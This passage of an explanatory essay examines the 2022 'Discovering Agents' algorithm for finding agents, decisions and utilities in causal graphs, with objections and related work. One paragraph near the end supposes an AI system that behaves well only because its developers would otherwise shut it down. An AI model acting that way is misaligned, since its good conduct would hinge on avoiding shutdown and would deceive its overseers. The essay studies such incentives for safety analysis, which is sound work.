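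But Kenton and colleagues later found the choice of graph ambiguous even for the recommender. To settle such cases, a modeller needs evidence from outside the diagram about which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

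## The 2022 algorithm for discovering agents

Kenton and colleagues proposed getting this evidence from experiments. Informally, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Their algorithm, based on this definition, uses the results of experiments on a system to identify which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which of them belong to the same agent.

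"Discovering Agents" explains the definition by contrasting a firm with a rock. The firm charges the price that brings in the most profit, and the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone who saw only the price and the rock could describe both as optimal, one for making money and the other for stopping water. But the firm is an agent because it would probably change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it.

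The contrast between the firm and the rock draws on Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons". The firm chose its price because of the effect it expected the price to have, whereas the rock's size doesn't depend on how the rock affects the water. Definitions that use only a system's actual behaviour, including some based on compression, may miss this difference.

The firm also has to find out about the change. If it didn't know that customers had become more price-sensitive, it would keep its old price, but it would still be an agent. The experiments must therefore change the world in ways the system can learn about. For a thermostat, or a trained program with frozen parameters, the result depends on whether the experimenter counts the creation process as part of the system.

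### Mechanism variables

An ordinary causal graph can't represent that a system would adapt its policy, because the policy is not one of the graph's variables. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable Ṽ for each variable V, which represents how V depends on its parents. They call the original variables object-level variables.

The mouse-on-ice example has three mechanism variables. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is the probability p that it keeps its footing, and Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) label these "policy", "iciness" and "cheese distribution" in a plainer summary, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*.

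A mechanised causal graph contains both object-level variables and mechanism variables. The object-level variables form the chain D → X → U, and each also has an arrow from its own mechanism variable. Arrows between mechanism variables reveal an agent. For example, Ũ → D̃ means that the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese tends to be.

Causal models usually leave out such arrows. Altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in Nepal as in the Netherlands, even though their altitudes are very different. The general assumption, called independent causal mechanisms, is that changing how one variable works does not change how any other works. Agents violate this assumption because their policies respond to how other things work.

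An intervention on a mechanism variable is pre-policy, meaning it applies to every trial, so the mouse can adapt to it. An intervention on an object-level variable is post-policy, meaning it affects a single trial after the mouse has finished learning. The experimenter measures the mouse's policy by watching many trials after the mouse has stopped changing its behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues adapted this construction from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), in which the modeller labels the decisions and utilities at the start. They removed the labels and asked whether experiments could recover them.

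### Terminal edges

An arrow into the mouse's policy shows that the mouse adapts to something, but not why. The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, although the ice matters only because it affects whether the mouse reaches the cheese.

To find out which variables an agent values for their own sake, the experimenter uses a structural mechanism intervention. This is a change to a variable's mechanism that makes the variable independent of its object-level parents:

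Pr(V | parents of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

For instance, the experimenter could flip a coin after each trial to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ended up. This removes the effect of X on U. Because the change applies to every trial, the mouse can learn that its position no longer matters.

An edge W̃ → Ṽ between mechanism variables is terminal if it meets two conditions:

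- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when structural mechanism interventions stop W from affecting its children.
- Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ when structural mechanism interventions stop V from affecting its children.

If the policy for V keeps responding to W̃ when W leads to nothing else, W matters to the agent for its own sake. If the response disappears once V has no effects, V was adapting because of its effects. A response that continued after V lost all its effects would need another explanation, such as a physical link between the two mechanisms.

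### Algorithm 1 and the mouse

Algorithm 1 draws the mechanised graph from experimental results. It begins with a procedure called leave-one-out causal discovery, which tests every ordered pair of variables. To test for an arrow from W to V, it holds all the other variables fixed, at values y, and compares two settings of W. It draws the arrow if, for some choice of y, w and w′,

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′)).

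Holding the other variables fixed separates direct effects from indirect ones. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets cheese, but only through its position. If the experimenter fixes the position and varies the choice, the chance of cheese stays the same, so the graph has no arrow D → U. The procedure also works when the graph has cycles, which are common among mechanism variables. For example, two competing firms may each set their prices partly in response to the other's pricing policy.

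The algorithm then checks that the result is a mechanised graph. Each object-level variable must have exactly one mechanism parent, and no arrow may run from an object-level variable to a mechanism variable. If either check fails, the algorithm returns an error. Otherwise it tests each edge between mechanism variables for the two conditions that make an edge terminal.

The mouse's odds show what these tests would find. Going right succeeds with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and going left succeeds with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The difference between them is

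(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The best policy is therefore to go right if p and q are on the same side of one half, and left if they are on opposite sides. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the difference is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 0.70 minus 0.30. Changing either q to 0.1 or p to 0.25 reverses its sign.

The formula also makes the cuts easy to make. When q is one half, the cheese is equally likely to be in either square, so the mouse has the same chance of getting it wherever it goes. When p is one half, the mouse's choice has no effect on its position. The difference is zero in both cases. The table is based on the assumption that the mouse goes right when it is indifferent.

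| Experiment | Change | Advantage of going right, before and after | Mouse's policy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese | q from 0.9 to 0.1, with p = 0.75 | +0.4, −0.4 | right, left |
| Make the floor icier | p from 0.75 to 0.25, with q = 0.9 | +0.4, −0.4 | right, left |
| Make the floor icier, with position cut off from cheese | p from 0.75 to 0.25, with q = 0.5 | 0, 0 | right, right |
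| Move the cheese, with choice cut off from position | q from 0.9 to 0.1, with p = 0.5 | 0, 0 | right, right |

Moving the cheese or making the floor icier changes the mouse's policy, so the graph has the edges Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃. The model has nothing downstream of the cheese to cut, so Ũ → D̃ automatically meets the requirement that the cheese matter for its own sake. The last row also shows that the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location when its choice doesn't affect where it ends up, so Ũ → D̃ is terminal.

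The mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese, so it stops responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The edge X̃ → D̃ is therefore not terminal.

A full run for the mouse involves six variables, or 30 ordered pairs. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' forum post asked how much computation the method takes. Zachary Kenton replied that he hadn't considered it in great detail but thought the time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but for each pair the algorithm as written may also have to try every combination of values for the other variables. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Kenton and colleagues note that faster discovery methods exist, though they usually require further assumptions. In the same thread, co-author Tom Everitt said that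 the work was mainly meant to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant".

### Algorithm 2: from edges to agents

Algorithm 2 converts the mechanised graph to a game graph, which is a causal influence diagram for one or more agents. For every terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, it marks V as a decision and W as a utility. The rest are chance variables. It then assigns each group of decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, regardless of the edges' direction, to one agent. Finally, it drops the mechanism variables.

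The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, Ũ → D̃. The algorithm therefore labels the choice a decision, getting cheese a utility, and position a chance variable, and it assigns the decision and the utility to one agent. This is the diagram the modeller would have drawn by hand. If a graph has no terminal edges, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

An actor-critic system, which uses two components to learn to earn reward, shows how the grouping works with more than one agent. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring. The actor chooses an action, and Kenton and colleagues model its utility as the critic's score for that action. The critic's utility increases as its prediction gets closer to the reward the system receives. A terminal edge links each component's policy to its own utility, but no terminal edge connects the two pairs, so the algorithm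 finds two agents.

This result bears on Christiano's objection, which arises when a modeller treats only the critic as an agent. The algorithm would reject that diagram because the actor's action is also a decision. But it doesn't supply a correct incentive analysis, because the test for instrumental control incentives works only for a single agent. The researchers wrote that someone would have to develop a multi-agent version.

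### Algorithm 3 and what a game graph leaves out

Algorithm 3 reverses Algorithm 2. It starts with a game graph and adds a mechanism variable for each object-level variable. It then uses d-separation, the rule for whether information can flow along a path, to find which mechanisms matter to each decision D. For each other variable V, it adds a hypothetical parent to V. If an unblocked path connects that parent to a utility that D affects, given D and whatever the agent observes, the algorithm draws an edge from V's mechanism to D's (Ṽ → D̃). The edge is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another of those utilities.

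Kenton and colleagues prove that, under assumptions described below, converting a game graph to a mechanised graph and back returns the original (Theorem 2). Converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back can lose information. It is guaranteed to return the original only if the mechanised graph could have come from a game that meets the same assumptions and every mechanism with an incoming edge from another mechanism also has an incoming terminal edge (Theorem 3).

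The redesigned content recommender, whose utility U is predicted clicks, fails this last requirement if its engineers trained the prediction model on past users. If those users' opinions, O, had reacted differently to posts, the training data would have been different and the model would predict different clicks. The mechanised graph therefore contains Õ → Ũ as well as Ũ → D̃, so the recommender's policy depends on how posts change opinions.

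The edge Õ → Ũ is not terminal because predicted clicks have no children in the model. With no effects to cut, Ũ keeps responding to Õ. Algorithm 2 rightly doesn't mark predicted clicks as a decision, but the game graph it produces leaves out the edge. The researchers concluded that a modeller can trust incentives read from a game graph only if the mechanisms of its chance and utility variables have no incoming arrows.

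### The five assumptions

Algorithm 1 needs no assumption about agents to recover a mechanised graph, as long as the experimenters can perform the interventions. The labels that Algorithm 2 adds are correct under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, in which every decision can affect a utility and every utility depends on some decision. Different agents' groups don't connect, which rules out agents that share a utility.
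2. After any intervention on the mechanisms, every agent chooses the policy that maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face, given the policies of the others.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed way. If several policies are equally good in every situation, an agent always picks the one that comes first in its own order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
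5. Experimenters can make each variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way they like.

The researchers adopted the first assumption because experiments of this sort cannot always distinguish one agent from two. If a person's decisions fell into two groups with no utility in common, each group could be planned without the other, and the experiments would give the same results as if two agents had made the decisions.

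The last assumption is easy to satisfy for the mouse, because its position has one parent with two values and so only four deterministic rules to try: follow the choice, reverse it, always go left, or always go right. But a two-valued variable with three two-valued parents has 256 possible rules. Software engineers might be able to impose all of them in a simulation, but nobody could do so in a market.

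### How Theorem 1 works

If a system is a game with certain decisions, utilities and agents, and it meets the five assumptions, then by Theorem 1, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 on it returns its true game graph.

The proof begins with the object-level arrows. An agent might ignore something it can observe, which would hide that information link from an experimenter. But experimenters can impose any rule on any variable (Assumption 5), so they can make the decision depend on everything the agent observes. Each information link then shows up as an ordinary causal arrow.

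The next step is to show that the algorithm finds every decision. Assumption 1 guarantees a path from the decision to one of the agent's utilities. The experimenters make each variable along the path copy the one before it and keep the decision from affecting any other variable. For the mouse, they remove the ice and always put the cheese on the right, so the mouse gets cheese exactly when it goes right. A rational mouse goes right (Assumption 2). The experimenters then reverse the rule for the utility by always putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse goes left. So there is an edge from the utility's mechanism to the policy, and it remains when the experimenters cut the utility off from everything it affects.

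To confirm that the edge is terminal, the experimenters stop the decision from affecting anything. Every policy then yields the same utility, and because agents break ties in a fixed way (Assumption 3), the policy does not change when the utility's mechanism does. The same experiment identifies the utility at the other end of the edge.

The proof must also rule out false labels, such as labelling the mouse's position a utility. If the experimenters cut a non-utility variable off from its children, changing its mechanism can't affect anyone's expected utility. A rational agent with fixed tie-breaking therefore has no reason to change its policy, so no terminal edge leaves the variable's mechanism. The grouping is correct because, under the first assumption, each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent.

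To rule out false decisions, the proof relies directly on Assumption 4, which forbids a chance variable from having a terminal edge into its mechanism. The theorem therefore assumes rather than shows that only decisions pass the test. Someone who suspects that the test would also pick out things that aren't agents will doubt the assumption for the same reason, and the proof gives no independent argument for it. Kenton and colleagues defend the assumption as a weak form of independent causal mechanisms, which many researchers already assume for systems without agents.

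### How much rationality the theorem presupposes

Assumption 2 requires much more than adaptation. The agent must learn of every change to the mechanisms, work out the consequences and respond perfectly, however little is at stake. If p and q are both 0.51, going right succeeds with probability 0.5002 and going left with probability 0.4998. If q then falls to 0.49, the mouse must switch sides. A mouse learning by trial and error would need millions of trials to notice the difference. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) makes a related criticism of game theory, whose classical models give the players complete knowledge of the game and so don't capture how real agents acquire it.

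The mechanised games that the researchers built on do not require agents to be perfectly rational. Hammond and colleagues let the modeller specify a "rationality relation" for each decision, which lists the policies an agent might adopt in response to the mechanisms it faces. The relation can describe an agent that settles for a policy within some margin of the best, or one that acts at random.

The choice of relation, which reflects how rational the modeller takes the mouse to be, can change which arrows appear. Suppose the mouse can smell where the cheese is, and the cheese is always on the right. Under ordinary best response, the mouse only has to do well in situations that arise, so a policy that ignores the smell and always goes right is among the best. That policy stops being among the best if the cheese is sometimes on the left, so there is an arrow from the cheese's distribution to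 the policy. Assumption 2 uses a stricter standard, called subgame perfection, which requires a good choice even in situations that never arise. The mouse must then head for the smell whatever the distribution, so the arrow disappears.

Finding a real decision takes much less than Assumption 2. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions that are enough:

- the model includes the agent's utility, or something on the way to it;
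- that variable matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour;
- experimenters can make some change that alters the agent's best policy;
- the agent's policy can respond to the change.

An ordinary mouse that eventually follows the cheese from right to left meets these conditions. Perfect rationality is needed mainly to prevent false positives.

For example, suppose the mouse learned to go left on very slippery floors and keeps doing so after the experimenters start handing out cheese by coin flip. Its policy still responds to the ice, although its position no longer affects the cheese. The algorithm could then mark position as a utility, as if the mouse valued being in a particular square. From these results alone, an experimenter couldn't tell whether the mouse likes the square or hasn't noticed the rules have changed.

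This resembles the problem Shah raised about utility functions. Any behaviour is perfectly rational for some odd enough goal, so an observer who assumes perfect rationality will sometimes explain a mistake by inventing a goal. The experiments narrow the possible goals considerably, because a goal has to explain how the mouse responds to many changes, not just what it did once. But the observer still has to decide how rational the mouse is.

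### Where mechanism variables come from

The algorithm also needs someone to separate mechanism variables from object-level ones, as Ryan Carey pointed out in a comment under Kenton and colleagues' forum post. Everitt replied that *Discovering Agents* should have drawn more attention to its Appendix B, which derives the separation from a repeated game. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the related complaint that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse model with mechanism variables but none in essentially the same model without them.

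The appendix uses a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and observes the payout. In the first of two rounds, the program picks arm A₁ and receives reward U₁, and in the second it picks A₂ and receives U₂. Each of these variables has a mechanism. Ã₁ and Ã₂ are the program's policies in the two rounds, and Ũ₁ and Ũ₂ are the payout rules.

A simple learner could stay with an arm if it pays and switch if it doesn't. Suppose it starts with the left arm. If the left arm always pays and the right arm never does, it wins and stays on the left. If the payouts are reversed, it loses and moves to the right. The payout rule therefore affects the second policy through an ordinary causal chain, Ũ₁ → U₁ → Ã₂.

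To get from these two rounds to a mechanised graph, Kenton and colleagues take two steps:

- They remove the first round's arm and reward from the graph. The chain through U₁ becomes a direct edge, Ũ₁ → Ã₂.
- They merge the two policies into a single variable Ã, and the two payout rules into a single variable Ũ. Observing Ã means observing the second policy, and intervening on Ã means setting both. The same goes for Ũ.

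The resulting graph has one object-level arrow, A → U, and a terminal edge Ũ → Ã. Algorithm 2 then marks the choice of arm (A) as a decision and the reward (U) as a utility.

The first step is necessary because the original graph contains arrows from an object-level variable to a mechanism variable, such as U₁ → Ã₂, which would make Algorithm 1 return an error. This step also explains why the arrow Ũ → Ã seems to run backwards in time, from a reward to the choice before it. Kenton and colleagues compare such arrows to Garrabrant's idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past. In the bandit, the influence comes from earlier rounds, which are similar enough to later ones for the program to learn from them.

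Two rounds are not always enough. If both arms always pay, the simple learner stays on the left, and if neither ever pays, it moves to the right. Its choice of arm makes no difference in either case, yet its policy still responds to the payout rule. The edge therefore fails the second condition for being terminal, and the algorithm would not count this learner as an agent. The experiments could find its goal only if it kept learning until its policy settled and broke ties in a fixed way. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues measure mechanisms after learning has converged, which strictly speaking would take infinitely many rounds.

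The construction answers part of Carey's objection. When a system plays the same game many times, the variables that change from round to round are object-level, and those that govern all the rounds are mechanisms. The modeller still has to decide what counts as a round and which object-level variables to include. A system that acts only once has no earlier rounds to learn from, so any adaptation has to come from its own reasoning or from the process that created it.

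Ånestrand, whose master's thesis Everitt helped to supervise, set out to describe precisely how to get from learning to a mechanised graph. He first models the learning process over time, including how each round updates the policy, and then derives a "temporally abstracted model" of what the system does once learning has converged. He compares the first model to Dennett's physical stance and the second to the intentional stance. A system that has finished learning is not automatically an agent, because the second model can be read as a model of an agent only under certain conditions.

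The journal version of *Discovering Agents* appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023 with a more cautious abstract than the preprint's. The preprint's abstract announced the first causal discovery algorithm for "discovering agents from empirical data". The journal abstract says the algorithm discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", wording that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*. The body of the preprint already included both qualifications, and it offers advice on choosing variables but no procedure for doing so. Both abstracts give the same informal definition of an agent.

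## What the algorithm counts as an agent, and the objections to it

The 2022 definition does not count a thermostat on a wall as an agent, because the thermostat's policy doesn't respond to changes in what its actions do. If someone replaces the heater it controls with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the machine on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But if its designers had known that the machine would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to do the opposite. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a thermostat considered together with its creation process is an agent.

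The two verdicts come from two experiments. Algorithm 1 draws no edge into the thermostat's policy when the experimenter swaps the heater in a finished house, but it draws one when the experimenter tells the designers about the swap before they begin. The designers would also choose a different rule if people preferred colder rooms, unless the designers learned that the switch wasn't connected to anything. The edge from people's comfort to the thermostat's policy is therefore terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels the switching a decision and the comfort a utility.

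### Frozen policies

Most programs trained by reinforcement learning resemble the thermostat. If engineers train a program to find cheese on the right and then freeze its parameters, it will still go right when the cheese is on the left, unless they retrain it. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but say that the learned policy "in general" is not one.

A system with fixed parameters can still be an agent if information about a change can reach it and alter what it does. Shah's minimax program for noughts and crosses has fixed code, but it reads the rules before each game and plays differently when three in a row loses. It would therefore pass the test without its programmers having to change it.

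The algorithm does not show which goal a trained program has learned, which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know. In their maze example, a program trained where every door is red may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. If the experimenter includes the training process and paints the doors blue before training starts, the program learns to reach blue doors. The algorithm then labels reaching doors as the utility, whichever goal the original program had learned. If the experimenter leaves out the training process, the algorithm does not count the frozen program as an agent and assigns it no goal. Neither result predicts where the program will go in a maze with blue doors and red objects.

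### Language-model agents with fixed weights

The borderline cases in *Discovering Agents* are thermostats and reinforcement learning, so readers have to infer from its definition whether language models count as agents. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, and reads the result. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most of these agents use models whose parameters stay fixed after training, so any adaptation must come from the input.

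A language model agent might control a building's heating with two commands, HEAT and COOL. Its prompt says that an electrician has crossed the wires, so each command now has the other's effect. If the agent responds by using COOL to warm the building, it has adapted to the change, which a thermostat could not do. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when told of a change, and they point out that people can be told in ordinary language. By the same standard, the heating agent counts as an agent even without its training process, at least with respect to this change.

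The result depends on what we call its policy. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) writes the policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the model's weights and c is its context, the text it is working from. Experience can change behaviour through either one. If the policy is the rule the agent follows in a particular context, the note about the wires changes the policy. But if the policy is the whole function from contexts to actions, the note is just another observation and leaves the function unchanged, so the function is as fixed as the thermostat's.

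The first reading fits better with how the researchers treat people. One could also describe a person as a fixed function from everything they have ever perceived to what they do next, and by that description no human would adapt either.

Besides passing this test, the agent should stop responding to changes in what people want if the prompt says that neither command does anything. An agent that had only learned to swap two commands whenever it read the word "crossed" would fail once the experimenters described a less familiar fault.

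Adaptation through the prompt also appears to be limited. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open-weight models had trouble using meanings defined in their context to solve tasks, even when their internal representations encoded those meanings. The same language-model agent could therefore pass the test for a change that resembles its training data but fail it for an unfamiliar one.

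### The thermometer

Even with the creation process included, an object's label depends on which other variables are in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is correct or incorrect. Three modellers choose different variables:

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
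|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| Thermometer and reading | left out | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | left out |

In the full model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale or if the factory interpreted blueprints differently. The second modeller has no variable for the blueprint, so a change of scale shows up as a change in which thermometer gets made. The third modeller has no variable for the reading, so nothing in that model comes after the thermometer. The blueprint still changes to produce a particular kind of thermometer, so the designer seems to value the thermometer for its own sake.

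The first two models are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism variable means something different in each. With the blueprint included, it represents how the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer. Without the blueprint, it represents which thermometer the factory produces. In general, if a modeller omits a utility but includes its parents, the algorithm labels the parents as utilities, and if the modeller omits a decision but includes its children, the algorithm labels the children as decisions.

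In a comment under the forum post, Zachary Kenton said he expected that merging variables could change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether the algorithm finds any agency. He said he had no results on this. All three thermometer models are consistent with his expectation, but it can't hold for every choice of variables. A model containing only the thermometer has no pair of object-level variables for the algorithm to connect, so the algorithm finds no agent.

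### Christiano's actor-critic case

The choice of diagram has practical consequences when someone uses it to rule out an incentive. Paul Christiano raised such a case, the actor-critic system, in a private communication in 2019. If R is the reward and Y is the critic's score for the action that the actor chooses, the critic's utility is

W = −(R − Y)²,

so the critic does best when its score matches the reward.

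Suppose action 1 leads to a state with a reward of 1, and action 2 to a state with a reward of 0. After training, the critic gives the actions scores of 1 and 0, and the actor chooses action 1. If the experimenter swaps the states that the actions lead to and both components relearn, the critic reverses its scores and the actor switches to action 2. But if the experimenter holds the critic's scores fixed during the swap, the actor stays with action 1, because it adapts to the world only through the critic.

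Kenton and colleagues agree with Christiano that it would be wrong to conclude that the actor-critic system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. An analyst could reach that conclusion from a reasonable diagram in which only the critic makes a decision. In this diagram, the critic's scores affect its utility W but not the state or the reward, because the critic influences the actor through the actor's policy, and an ordinary influence diagram has no arrows between policies. The analyst would therefore find no instrumental control incentive on either.

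Kenton and colleagues' algorithm rejects this diagram, but the incentive test doesn't apply to the two-agent diagram that replaces it. To get an answer, they draw a coarser diagram with fewer variables and a single agent, which does have instrumental control incentives on the state and the reward. They regard both the coarser diagram and the two-agent one as accurate. They trust the coarser diagram's answer because it matches what they already believed about the system, so it is not independent evidence for that belief.

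A commenter under Kenton and colleagues' post preferred yet another single-agent model, in which the critic's estimates are part of the actor's decision rule. An analyst who finds no incentive in one diagram should therefore check diagrams with more and less detail before calling a system safe.

### One recommender graph, two systems

The second modelling error is in the redesigned content recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks. Its graph in the 2021 analysis could describe two different systems. In one, engineers train the prediction model on records of past users, including users whose opinions the posts had changed. In the other, they derive predicted clicks from the user's original opinions in a way that excludes the posts' effects on opinions.

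The earlier click rates show how an experiment would separate them. The political post at first polarises users with probability 0.6. The experimenters then find a way to stop it polarising anyone. In each case the engineers rebuild the prediction model and retrain the program. The numbers are illustrative.

| Prediction model | Chance of polarising | Predicted clicks, apolitical post | Predicted clicks, political post | Post shown |
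|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past users | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.42 | political |
| Fitted to past users | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | apolitical |
| Excludes changes in opinion | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | apolitical |
| Excludes changes in opinion | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | apolitical |

Only the first system changes its policy when posts stop changing opinions. Kenton and colleagues take this dependence as a sign that the first system influences users in a goal-directed way. They also acknowledge that the ambiguity casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general, including several papers that some of them wrote.

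The long comment under Kenton and colleagues' post describes a further problem in the same graph. The model of the user represents how the user behaves, so it looks like a mechanism variable, but the graph includes it among the object-level variables. If the researchers themselves could classify it either way, a modeller without their experience would have little basis for choosing.

### Where Algorithm 2 gives the wrong answer

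Kenton and colleagues describe two games in which they think Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph but Algorithm 2 derives the wrong result from it. Both games violate the assumption that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate connected group.

In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe. The human knows the preferences, the robot watches the human, and each acts twice. Because they share a single utility, terminal edges link all four decisions to it, and Algorithm 2 assigns the decisions to one agent. This is a serious failure for anyone interested in correction or shutdown, because an analyst can't ask whether the robot defers to the human if the graph contains only one agent.

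The researchers suggest a possible repair based on "sufficient recall", a condition an agent meets if the arrows showing how its decision rules depend on one another never form a cycle. The human's best way of acting depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on how the human acts. Treating them as one agent could therefore produce a cycle, and the algorithm could then split them. However, a single agent that forgets its earlier observations can also violate the condition, so the repair might split that agent into two.

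The other failure involves an agent whose decision has no downstream effect on its own utility. An example is a homeowner who leaves a light on at night and cares only about whether a burglar comes. The burglar can't see the light before setting out, but he knows the homeowner's habit of leaving it on, and that habit deters him. Tonight's light affects his chance of being caught but not whether he comes. In the graph, the homeowner's policy influences the burglar's policy, which influences the homeowner's utility, but no path leads from the light itself to that utility.

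Algorithm 2 therefore labels both the light and the homeowner's utility as chance variables, and identifies only the burglar as an agent. This makes sense under the theorem's assumptions, because each agent takes the other's policy as given, so the homeowner would have no reason to prefer the light on. But real agents do make threats and build reputations. An AI system that behaved well only because its developers would otherwise shut it down could have the same structure, if the developers' decision depended on its general policy and not on any single action. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

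### Carey's objection and Everitt's reply

These failures arise after someone has classified each variable as object-level or as a mechanism. In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey questioned whether anyone could do this for a physical system. No variable in such a system is labelled "policy", so an investigator has to decide what counts as one, and Carey asked whether a spinal reflex does.

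Carey also asked what counts as a representation of the agent's influence on the world. An action can't change the policy that produced it, so the policy has to be affected by something that exists beforehand, such as a belief about what the action will do. Does an ant fight because something inside it represents a wish to protect its queen, and how accurate must its belief about the coming battle be? Carey doubted that such questions had objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to clarify how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

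In reply, Everitt pointed to the derivation in Appendix B. He added that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. He also wanted to develop a notion of "proper agents", which don't merely inherit their agency from the process that made them. A human would qualify because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while the ant probably would not. He called these thoughts half-developed.

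The derivation works for the bandit program, where a round is easy to identify. For the reflex, the result depends on what counts as a round. If a round is one tap on one person's knee, the reflex will stay much the same even when the kick is made useless or harmful, so the test finds no agent. If a round is a generation, natural selection can change the reflex, so the test may find an agent. Appendix B provides a way to divide the variables in both cases, but it doesn't specify which division answers Carey's question.

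People also adapt in ways that don't fit into rounds. As the long comment under Kenton and colleagues' post pointed out, someone who can reflect on their behaviour may change their whole policy after a single event. The event is an object-level variable and the policy is a mechanism, and Algorithm 1 rejects any graph with an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. The same problem would arise for a language-model agent that changed its approach for the rest of a task after reading one surprising result.

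The idea of inherited agency also has a drawback. In the original example, a rock is the right size to block a pipe by accident. If a mason cuts an identical rock to fit an identical pipe, and would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe, then the second rock together with the mason counts as an agent, while the first rock does not. This is a reasonable description of the rocks' histories, and it agrees with Hubinger and colleagues, who said that the optimiser behind a bottle cap is its designer, but it doesn't help predict what either rock will do next.

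On Carey's second question, the definition doesn't require an agent to have an internal representation. The ant passes the test if it would stop fighting when fighting no longer protected the queen, whatever is going on inside it. Someone who thinks agency requires an internal representation would not accept this answer.

The idea of a proper agent comes closest to what Carey was asking for, since it concerns the system as it is now. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later developed a similar idea in *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023) by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. They use Dennett's four levels, in which a system adapts by evolution, experience, planning, or learning from others. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, whereas a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They suggest that language models probably belong on the last level, partly because people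 can teach them some things in the prompt.

They propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs after a change, and which changes of environment and goal it can handle. A modeller then no longer has to decide whether the creation process is part of the agent. The thermostat adapts over the time it takes to design a new one, and the heating agent adapts within one prompt. This answers Carey better than Appendix B does, although the modeller still has to choose which variables to test.

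### Interpreting a system without its history

Another approach ignores the creation process. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether someone could consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly and has to infer it from observations.

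Their candidate systems are machines with an internal state m that changes with each input, possibly at random, and an output ω(m) that depends only on that state. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of an imagined world. It must meet two conditions:

- When an input arrives, the machine's next state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, would produce.
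- The machine's output must be the optimal action for its belief, so that ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)), where π\* is the optimal policy for the decision problem.

Biehl and Virgo use an example from the engineer Edward Sondik to show that such machines exist. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine takes the first action when the number is below 0.1188 and the second otherwise.

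Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is "certain" that the world is in the second state, and it takes the first action. In the imagined world, this action leads to each hidden state with probability 0.5. The input 1 then arrives with probability 0.2 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first state after an input of 1 should be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's equations give the same result, moving its state from 0 to 0.25.

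The imagined world doesn't have to match the real one, because a system can reason consistently from a false model. The interpretation therefore depends only on the machine. Biehl and Virgo say that one way their definition differs from that of Kenton and colleagues is that it leaves out the creation process.

This reverses some of the verdicts. A frozen policy that solves Sondik's problem counts as an agent because it updates its beliefs and acts on them correctly. A thermostat can count too, if we interpret it as believing that the room is cold and reward it for switching on when it is. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat is still the same agent, but it now has a false model of what its switch does. Two physically identical rocks always get the same verdict.

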